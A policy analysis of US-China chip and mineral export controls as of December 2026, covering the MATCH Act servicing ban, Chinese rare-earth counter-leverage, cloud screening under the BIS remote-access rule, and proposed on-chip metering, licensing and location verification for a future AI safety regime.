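The MATCH Act, the equipment bill that Congress was considering in early December, would end most allied servicing at China's leading chipmakers. The House version, introduced in April as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a licence for all servicing at "covered facilities" and set a policy of denying those licences. These facilities would include every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and the foundry Hua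 Hong. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the restrictions would also cover spare parts and technical support.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with one possible 90-day extension. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. The House text covers foreign products with any controlled American content, however little. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

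Zhang (2026) writes in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate bill would require American action against allied companies only if diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security. The House version has no such test and would expire after five years. ChinaTalk, however, considers the two versions identical in substance.

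The bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expected Congress to do so.

Allied governments object mainly to Washington making the decision for them. After European ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Clubic's *Guerre des puces* notes that the EU could invoke its blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. If it did, ASML might break European law by obeying an American ban on servicing scanners in China.

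ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. Those figures look too high for servicing alone. On ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the loss would be €4.6–4.9 billion, not far below the €5.62 billion that servicing and upgrading machines for customers worldwide brought in during 2023. Dassen's estimate probably includes lost sales of new scanners.

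### How Chinese fabs could adapt

The engineers who service foreign tools in China are mostly Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit them locally or use subcontractors, so if the companies left, fabs could hire the same people at higher salaries. ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands for difficult work, and Chinese fabs would miss them most when an unusual fault appeared.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese source of lasers and describes a large unofficial market in parts made from leaked designs. In its reading, the bill's wording leaves unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for a scanner that ASML could not service. Fabs could switch to Chinese tools for etching and deposition, but not yet for lithography.

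The fabs could also use the months between the bill's passage and its deadline to buy parts, as Huawei did with memory in 2024. The House drafters evidently anticipated this, because officials who wanted the 90-day extension would have to report what they had done to prevent equipment stockpiling.

A ban might also give Chinese toolmakers machines to study. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that a Chinese team broke a scanner while trying to learn how it worked, then asked ASML to fix it. If that is true, the team still needed ASML, which could have learned something about the attempt from the request. Without ASML's support, fabs would have less reason to keep the machines intact. According to Hindustan Times, Graphien warned in December 2026 that scanners would probably pass to Shanghai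 Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data.

A servicing ban would also deprive foreign governments of information. In 2024 Graphien wrote that no Chinese company could run ASML's immersion scanners in secret, because ASML accounted for every one. ASML's records would be very useful to a safety regime for estimating Chinese chip production. Under a ban, ASML could no longer update them, and inspectors would have to find out for themselves which machines still worked and where they were.

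### Whether a safety rule could use this leverage

A safety agreement needs penalties that governments can impose when a country breaks its terms and lift when it complies. Restricting servicing seems well suited to this because suppliers provide it continuously. A government could first delay an upgrade, then withhold parts, and allow both again after the dispute ended.

Graphien described an even more precise method, in which ASML would remotely install software that reduced a scanner's overlay accuracy to the level American rules allowed, then restore it if the rules changed. The scanner would still be useful for making older chips. Graphien suggested this as a way for ASML to keep its Chinese business, but a safety agreement could use the same method. But a fab could refuse the update or try to reverse it, and once ASML had degraded one machine, every Chinese customer would have reason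 to disconnect its own scanners from ASML.

Both methods would act too slowly to stop a dangerous training run. Developers would train on chips they already had, and a servicing ban would take months to affect a fab's output. Even then, finished chips would keep arriving, because SMIC's Ascends take about eight months to make. Servicing would work better as a way to press Beijing for something it could grant over a year or two, such as letting inspectors count chips at the fabs.

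The threat could probably work fully only once. If the Netherlands and Japan carried it out, Chinese companies would hire the engineers, find other parts and avoid depending on foreign service again, even if the supply resumed. The United States has already used most of its own leverage by barring American toolmakers from advanced fabs. The remaining leverage depends largely on Dutch and Japanese companies and may not last long. UBS analysts expect China to manufacture immersion scanners in high volume between about 2028 and 2031, though Brown's estimate of the 2030s would give allied governments longer.

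The MATCH Act would use up this leverage without asking Beijing for anything on AI safety. As introduced in the House, it would let American officials lift their controls on an ally's companies once that ally had imposed equivalent controls, but not in return for a Chinese commitment. An administration might have some room to bargain over how strictly it enforced the law. The Dutch government prefers to license exports case by case. If it and Japan licensed servicing the same way, with short-term licences that they could renew or refuse, they could still threaten to withhold servicing in a safety negotiation.

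## China's mineral export controls as counter-leverage

If the Netherlands ordered ASML to stop servicing scanners in China, Beijing could respond by withholding minerals that Dutch, Japanese and American manufacturers need. China produces almost all of the world's gallium and refines most of its rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. In 2025 China restricted exports of both, and Washington withdrew or postponed some of its newer chip restrictions as part of the deals that eased the shortage. Any plan to govern Chinese AI through Western chokepoints has to allow for such retaliation, even if China never becomes independent in chips.

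### What the minerals do and where they come from

An AI processor is mostly silicon, which many countries can supply. The controlled minerals matter more in the equipment around the processor. Gallium nitride chips convert electricity efficiently in power supplies, and gallium arsenide is used in lasers and radio chips. Germanium improves the glass fibres that carry data between servers. Chipmakers also combine it with silicon in some transistors.

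The heavier rare earths matter most in magnets. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to neodymium magnets to keep them strong when hot. Motors with neodymium magnets position wafers inside chipmaking tools and move the heads in hard disks. Beijing also controls exports of yttrium, whose oxide toolmakers use to coat the inside of etching machines because it resists plasma.

| Mineral | China's share of world output |
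|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary, low-purity metal (2025) |
| Germanium | Largest producer and exporter; no percentage published (2025) |
| Antimony | 36% of mined output (2025) |
| Natural graphite | About 80% (2025) |
| Rare earths for magnets | 60% of mined output, 91% of refined output (2024) |

The 2025 figures are US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rare-earth figures are from the International Energy Agency, as reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). They combine light and heavy magnet metals, and China's share of the heavy ones alone is probably higher.

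China's advantage lies mainly in refining. Assuming mined and refined totals roughly match, China refined about three-quarters of the magnet rare earths that other countries mined in 2024. Gallium has no mines of its own, and refiners extract it from the liquid left over when they turn bauxite into alumina, so a country can export bauxite for decades without producing any gallium. Germanium is mostly a by-product of zinc smelting and coal burning.

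A Chinese ban on mineral sales to the United States would first affect American companies that make power chips, optical parts, magnets and weapons. It would not directly stop TSMC from making Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Much of Beijing's influence over chip policy therefore probably comes from the damage it can do to other industries.

### How the controls grew

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government require licences for goods, technology and services that affect national security. An exporter who sells without one can be fined up to ten times the value of the deal. The law also allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests.

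Beijing has often used these powers soon after an American trade or technology measure:

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | October 2022 chip controls already in force | Requires licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
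| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to affiliates | Widens its rare-earth controls; adds industrial diamonds and battery technology |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban |
| November 2026 | Extends that suspension, then restricts remote use of chips | Extends its own suspensions and threatens countermeasures |

The October 2025 controls went furthest. They would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials would have reviewed applications linked to advanced chips case by case. Washington's foreign direct product rule similarly covers some goods made abroad.

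Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that exporters still needed Chinese licences and that a separate ban on sales to American military users remained in force. Beijing could therefore slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

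On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US and China had extended their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China then extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to the same date. The US also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to that date, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

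### Beijing's response to the November chip rule

The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban had a separate deadline of 27 November 2026. Ten days before that, just after Washington announced its rule on remote use of chips, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Letting the suspension expire would have been the easiest countermeasure, because the ban would have returned without a new announcement.

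On 24 November the ministry instead extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027 and kept stricter checks on graphite sales on hold, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). By early December, China had not used its minerals to retaliate against the chip rule.

China announced export controls on robots on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, including some that can move at 20 kilometres an hour or more, and for related software. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reason as national security, because such robots can do reconnaissance and dispose of explosives. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as retaliation for July's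 American restrictions on foreign robots.

The robot controls are weak evidence that China carried out its threat. Beijing announced them two weeks after the chip rule and may have chosen the date partly as a reply, but officials probably needed longer than that to draft detailed limits on speed, temperature and communications. The controls also apply to sales worldwide and hurt Chinese companies. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which earns 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8% the day after the announcement, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*.

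Chinese officials and scholars say the threat still stands. Zhou Mi, a Commerce Ministry researcher, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what to do. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further.

### What the controls bought

Washington's clearest concession is the suspension of the affiliates rule. A company on the Entity List can sometimes buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. BIS didn't give this reason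 when it extended the suspension, but the matching deadlines of the two suspensions support the law firm's account.

The United States made another concession in 2025, when it restored China's access to chip design software in exchange for rare earth magnets. The evidence that H20 sales were also a concession is weaker. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed sales of the chip were part of the magnet deal, but Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had also lobbied hard for them, and Lutnick had reason to present an unpopular decision as a trade.

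All three restrictions were less than four months old when Washington changed course. The older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place, as did the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory. A president may find a rule easier to drop before companies and allied governments have adapted to it, and may even introduce one partly to trade it away. So far, China's minerals have helped it undo or delay new American restrictions, but not remove those that most hold back its chip industry.

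The threat of a mineral ban did not stop Washington from issuing a new restriction, the remote-use rule, a week after both sides had put the truce extension into effect. Beijing could still use that threat to discourage strict enforcement.

The United States also disputes whether China has kept its side of the deal. In October 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that rare earths were arriving from China, but not in the agreed amounts or at the agreed pace, according to Mint's *'Fully and immediately'*. He added that some Chinese departments seemed cooperative and others more bureaucratic, so the shortfall may not all be deliberate. Still, Beijing could apply pressure by slowing export licensing, and it would be hard to prove that the delays were intentional.

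### How fast each side could replace what it lost

How long a manufacturer can survive an embargo depends on its stock and on how much it can get from elsewhere:

Months of supply = months of normal use in stock ÷ (1 − share of normal supply replaced)

Suppose a company's gallium stock would last three months with no new supply. If the company can buy 60% of its normal supply elsewhere, the stock lasts 7.5 months, and at 90% it lasts 30 months. Small illicit flows can therefore make an embargo much less urgent, whether the embargo is on gallium for America or memory chips for China.

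Gallium is easy to reroute because buyers need little of it and cannot easily tell where a refined batch came from. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some companies brought gallium and germanium in through third countries during the 2024–25 ban, but that the United States still had shortages.

New sources of supply would take longer. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported that Western governments were funding refineries and trying to restart dormant plants, but it expected none to reach a useful scale within a year, and probably not for years. But President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China on rare earths within ten months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a post on a minor website.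 The post doubts this because China makes 94% of rare earth magnets, and it expects Chinese dominance to last until at least 2030.

| What one side withholds | How the other copes at first | When it might have its own supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium | Stocks and purchases through third countries | Probably several years |
| Refined rare earths and magnets | Stocks and weaker or redesigned magnets | Perhaps after 2030 |
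| Nvidia's AI chips | Existing chips, smuggling and rented compute | Already has some, but far below demand |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stocks and unofficial purchases | Limited production from late 2026, with poor yields |
| Immersion lithography machines | The 343 already imported | 2028–31 on UBS's estimate; some time in the 2030s on Brown's |

The dates for minerals are much less certain than the table may suggest, because they come from news coverage rather than from plans for particular refineries. Still, engineers have understood the chemistry of refining gallium and rare earths for decades, and the main obstacle is commercial. A refinery that opens during an embargo may lose money once Beijing lifts it and prices fall, so investors want a government to guarantee a price or a buyer. China, by contrast, already spends heavily on lithography and still cannot make enough good machines.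 Over ten years, the United States and its allies should therefore find it easier to replace Chinese minerals than China will to replace Dutch scanners.

Over a few months China has the advantage, because its customers use up the minerals it sells. A magnet factory that runs out of dysprosium has to stop or change its product, whereas Chinese data centres and lithography scanners would keep running for some time after Western supplies stopped.

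### The cost of using a chokepoint

A complete mineral embargo would hurt China too. Reimposing the rare-earth controls would "blow up" the truce, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, in line with the existing deal, and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). China could also lose computing power. Hutong Research estimated that Chinese companies were getting about 30% of their AI computing power from overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*), and Washington had not yet shown how strictly it would enforce the new rule on them. Xi also wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

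Beijing's threat may still be real despite its restraint in November. A government may hold back its strongest measure because the threat is worth more than the embargo itself, and China did impose severe controls in 2025. But a supplier that expects heavy retaliation can credibly threaten an embargo only over an issue that matters more to it than the likely losses. China's 99% share of the gallium market therefore gives it less influence over ordinary disputes than its size suggests.

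The same reasoning applies to Western chokepoints in a safety regime. Suppose China refused to let inspectors into one data centre, and the Netherlands and Japan considered refusing to service China's lithography scanners. China's April 2025 licensing rules cover rare-earth sales to every country, so Beijing could delay magnets for Dutch and Japanese factories within weeks, well before a servicing ban did much damage to Chinese fabs. The two governments might accept those delays to stop a training run they thought catastrophically dangerous. They would be much less likely to accept them over a late declaration or a disputed chip count, though a working regime would face such breaches far more often.

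China's controls also encourage other countries to depend less on its minerals, much as American chip controls encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Tom's Hardware doubted that the 2025 suspension would restore buyers' confidence, and two-month renewals give them little reassurance. If Western refineries reached a useful scale around 2030, and China began making immersion scanners in volume at about the same time, each side would have less power to hurt the other. Western governments could then enforce a safety rule with less fear of a magnet shortage, but they would also have less to withhold from China.

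## What hardware mechanisms and cloud screening can reach

The case for keeping China supplied with chips assumes that a future safety regime would work through technology that Western governments control. That is true of features built into a chip, which need the help of the company that designed it, but not of customer checks at a data centre, which need authority over the company that runs it.

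Several of the instruments do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness: usable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' records, physical inspections and export controls are usable now. Most features built into a chip to measure or limit its work still need research and development, although a treaty would rely on them most.

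### Reporting how much a chip has computed

An H100 already measures its operations, memory traffic and power use. Nvidia could turn those measurements into usage reports by changing the chip's firmware (its built-in software) so that the chip signed each reading with a secret key. The signature would show that the reading came from a real chip and hadn't been altered in transit. Someone would then have to collect the readings and add them up across thousands of chips.

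Engineers designed the existing counters to find faults, not to detect cheating, and a chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. Ansari thinks the counters could support domestic rules, where data-centre operators have reason to cooperate, but that a treaty would need something closer to the sealed processor in the flexHEG proposal.

Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop reliable on-chip metering, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work began in early 2027, enough metered chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. UBS expects China to be making immersion lithography machines in volume by about 2028–31. Chinese developers could therefore be moving to domestic chips before American chips with reliable meters become common.

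### Licensing a chip from a distance

A remote licence would work much like prepaid credit:

1. The licensing authority signs a digital licence with a private key that only it holds. The licence allows one chip to do a set amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits.
3. The chip deducts from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

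In one proposal from the think tank RAND, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed. Another design would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, so an attacker could not defeat the system at a single point. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that they would need to be larger to withstand serious attacks.

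The H100 already has some of the groundwork, since it has secret keys set at manufacture and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. But Nvidia could not reliably add a licence requirement to the H100s and H200s already in China, because their owners could decline to install the new firmware.

Remote licensing would let Washington keep control over chips after export, which ordinary sales do not allow. For that reason, Beijing would probably refuse to buy chips that require remote licences. It discouraged purchases of the H20 on suspicion of hidden features alone, and remote licensing would openly give Washington a way to disable Chinese data centres.

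China could also attack the mechanism. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this for thousands of chips. The more serious danger is that a state tampers with the design or the production line, which would affect every chip at once. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break. Checking chips inside China for those signs would still require Beijing's consent.

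### Limiting how chips connect

Slow links between chips would hinder large training runs. Under one proposal, a chip could communicate quickly only with an approved group of other chips, and at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. Nvidia's slowed-down H800 could still communicate at 400 gigabytes a second.

Unlike licensing, a limit fixed in the circuits would keep working in China even if Nvidia never had contact with the chip again. But the designer would have to build it in before manufacture, and Ansari rates such chips as speculative. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs without crippling ordinary scientific computing.

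Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between computers, which would weaken any such limit. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest ones.

Data-centre operators can instead restrict the network equipment around the chips, an approach Ansari rates as near-term. This needs no help from the chip's designer, so it could work on Huawei chips if Beijing agreed.

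### Screening the customers of data centres

Cloud screening is the most developed of these instruments because cloud companies already collect most of the required information for billing, including how a customer's chips are connected. Checking who ultimately owns a customer takes more work, and Ansari rates it as near-term, mainly because providers would have to coordinate.

If cloud companies don't coordinate, a customer can divide its work among several of them so that none sees the total. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

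Providers can also try to work out what a customer is doing without reading its data. In tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

Cloud screening does not depend on who made the chip. A cloud company could screen the customers of a data centre full of Huawei processors if its government required it to.

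### Which chips the instruments could cover

The table shows where each instrument's conditions hold. The foundry matters because a government could order it to make only chips with a required feature, even if the designer objected.

| What the instrument needs | US chip in the United States | US chip in a third country | US chip inside China | Huawei chip in China or abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
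| A cooperating designer (reporting, licensing, link limits) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for features added before sale | No, unless Beijing agrees |
| Signing keys (reporting, licensing) | Nvidia or a US authority could hold them | Same | Same | Huawei or Beijing would hold them |
| Firmware updates (reporting, licensing) | Yes | Usually, if the operator installs them | Only if the owner chooses to install them | Only from Huawei |
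| A foundry under allied authority (all built-in features) | Yes, mainly TSMC | Yes | Yes, for future chips | No, if SMIC made the chip |
| A cloud firm under allied law (screening) | Yes | Depends on the operator and host country | No | Not in China; abroad, depends on the host country |

The premise is therefore right about features built into chips. If Chinese developers switched to Huawei chips, Washington could not require any of these features in them. Huawei could presumably build a meter or a licence check too, but Beijing would decide whether to require it.

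Today's H200s lack these features, so the third column supports the case for sales less than it may appear to. Sales would preserve this kind of control only if the chips had new features that Chinese buyers accepted, and if developers still wanted those chips in the 2030s.

### The American rule on rented compute

The United States has begun to use cloud screening, though for national security rather than to limit dangerous training everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under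 American arms embargoes.

In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip ≈ 758 chips

Those chips would draw about half a megawatt, while BIS's guidance in May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the computing limit, and the National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are already enough.

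This is far below the scale of a leading training run. Even at full theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that would have required a report under President Biden's order. The limit applies to the capacity a data centre provides, whether customers use it to train or run a model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips across its sites.

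Suppliers must check that their customers screen their own customers. A company selling servers to a Malaysian data centre, for example, must obtain evidence that the data centre checks who owns or controls the firms renting its chips. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies to a non-Chinese company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

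The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Those reports could also help a safety regulator, because they would show where many of the chips in these countries had gone.

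The remote-access rule exempts compute that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. The exemption covers much of the business of companies like ByteDance, but its limits are hard to enforce because the same chips can train a recommender or a language model. The 95% result came from distinguishing AI training from other computing, which is probably easier than telling one AI system from another.

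### The dispute over legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 that rented compute fell outside its export rules and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt that BIS has authority for every part of the remote access rule.

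BIS avoids the problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. When a data centre starts using an American chip for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change in use as a new transfer, even though the chip has not moved. This approach seems easiest to defend when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because BIS can attach conditions to an export. It is harder to defend for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

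BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has advised companies in violation to turn themselves in. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

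The administration also seems to have disagreed internally about the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### Where the rule stops

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. As the National Law Review points out, a Chinese company could rent compute there without triggering the rule. This is an odd gap in a rule against foreign access, although American authorities could monitor those data centres more easily than any abroad.

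In practice, the rule does not reach a Chinese data centre that uses Chinese chips, because the data centre does not need an American supplier and the US government cannot inspect its customer records. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries, but that may send more of them to SMIC, where fifteen companies were already competing for capacity.

The reach of American rules over Chinese chips sold abroad is less clear. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascends, "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The legal basis is presumably that Huawei and its foundries used American technology to make them. If a Malaysian company installed Ascends, Washington could therefore threaten to penalize it or cut off its Nvidia supplies. But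 Washington would have no keys or firmware to control the chips, and its legal claim would weaken as Chinese fabs replaced American tools.

The host country would have a more secure basis for acting. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Such a requirement could cover Huawei's chips as easily as Nvidia's. For now, Huawei has few chips to export because it cannot meet demand at home.

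### Whether the rule closes a window on Chinese training

Hutong Research estimates that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI computing power from overseas data centres, so a rule that pushes this work into China could reduce safety. A training run in Malaysia leaves records with a company outside Beijing's control, and a government could ask for them. If the same run moves to a data centre in Inner Mongolia, foreign regulators lose the chance to request those records and the ability to cut off the customer.

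Defenders of the rule can reply that there was little monitoring. Biden's 2023 order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, until Trump revoked it. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, but the warning did not provide regulators with regular reports. In November 2026, outside researchers were still examining finished Chinese models to work out which chips had trained them.

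American intelligence agencies may have seen more than this suggests. Kratsios's accusation about Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand suggests the US government had, or thought it had, some information about overseas use. But no public evidence shows that any government systematically monitored Chinese training runs in rented data centres or checked the resulting models for danger.

The reply is persuasive about the losses the rule has caused so far, but less so about those it may cause later. A safety regime that started in 2030 could require those data centres to report large training runs, using records they already keep. This would require neither new chips nor Beijing's permission, whereas each of the hardware features would require at least one of the two. If Chinese customers have left by then, that option will be much less useful.

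The rule need not drive all Chinese customers out of data centres abroad. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and could approve rentals on condition that the data centre reports how much compute each Chinese customer uses and whether it is training a large model. Foreign regulators would then know more about Chinese customers' computing than they did before November. The published rule depends mainly on who owns the customer, so BIS would have to add those conditions itself, and Chinese companies might prefer weaker chips at home to supervised ones abroad. The licences BIS grants or refuses around the February deadline should give the first indication of whether it will allow supervised rentals.

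## Fitting location verification to exported chips now

Most chip features that could measure or limit AI training are years from production. Location verification, a way to check roughly where a chip is, could come much sooner because it needs little more than a secret key in the chip, an internet connection and a few servers with accurate clocks. Nvidia already has software that reports where its chips are, and in early December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to require some kind of location check on exported chips.

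### The argument from timing

Supporters of acting now say it is easiest to add location verification before a chip leaves the seller. A chip sold without it may stay in use for years, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of these chips grows as long as governments wait. If Chinese developers also move to Huawei, an American requirement will apply to fewer of their new chips each year. Ansari similarly argues that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware rules in general to work is getting shorter.

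The cost of waiting depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose every chip lasts five years. The table shows what share of the chips in use at the end of 2030 would have the feature:

| First year with the feature | If sales stay level | If sales double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80% | 97% |
| 2028 | 60% | 90% |
| 2029 | 40% | 77% |
| 2030 | 20% | 52% |

When sales grow quickly, most chips in use are nearly new, so starting late has less effect on the share of chips with location verification. The number of chips left out can still be large. If companies sold 1 million chips in 2026 and doubled sales every year, starting in 2029 would leave out 7 million, and Barnett thinks training a leading model takes at most 100,000.

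Chips that have already been sold might also be able to get the feature, so the argument goes too far if it assumes that only unsold chips can. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, and they consider those especially valuable because they could work on chips already in use. The H100's built-in key might make this possible, but the owner would still have to install the update. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips next year has a good reason to install it, but a company in China that expects no more chips has very little reason to.

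The case for fitting location verification now is strongest for China, where Washington has already missed one opportunity to require it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records reported by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The published conditions for those sales did not include a location check, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200. The next large legal delivery will probably be the RTX PRO 5500, due in early 2027. If Nvidia fills the share of orders it expects to, Chinese companies will receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards, probably also without a location check.

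### How a server measures the distance to a chip

The method that O'Gara and colleagues describe uses "landmark" servers, whose positions the regulator knows:

1. A landmark server opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and notes how long it took.
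4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the calculation halves the delay:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away (200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2). Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, so the limit rises to 750 km if the owner might be using a radio or satellite link.

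The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. Some systems allow for this by using the typical speed of internet traffic. If that were 100,000 km a second, a delay of 5 milliseconds would suggest a distance of 250 km. This estimate is tighter than a limit calculated from the speed of light but, unlike that limit, it can be beaten with a faster connection. By renting a direct fibre line, an owner could make a chip 500 km away look only 250 km away.

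A loose limit on reply time is enough for many countries. Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server within 12 milliseconds shows that the chip is in neither Hainan nor mainland China. Verifying a chip in Hanoi is harder, because the Chinese border is only about 130 km away and a server in the city would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

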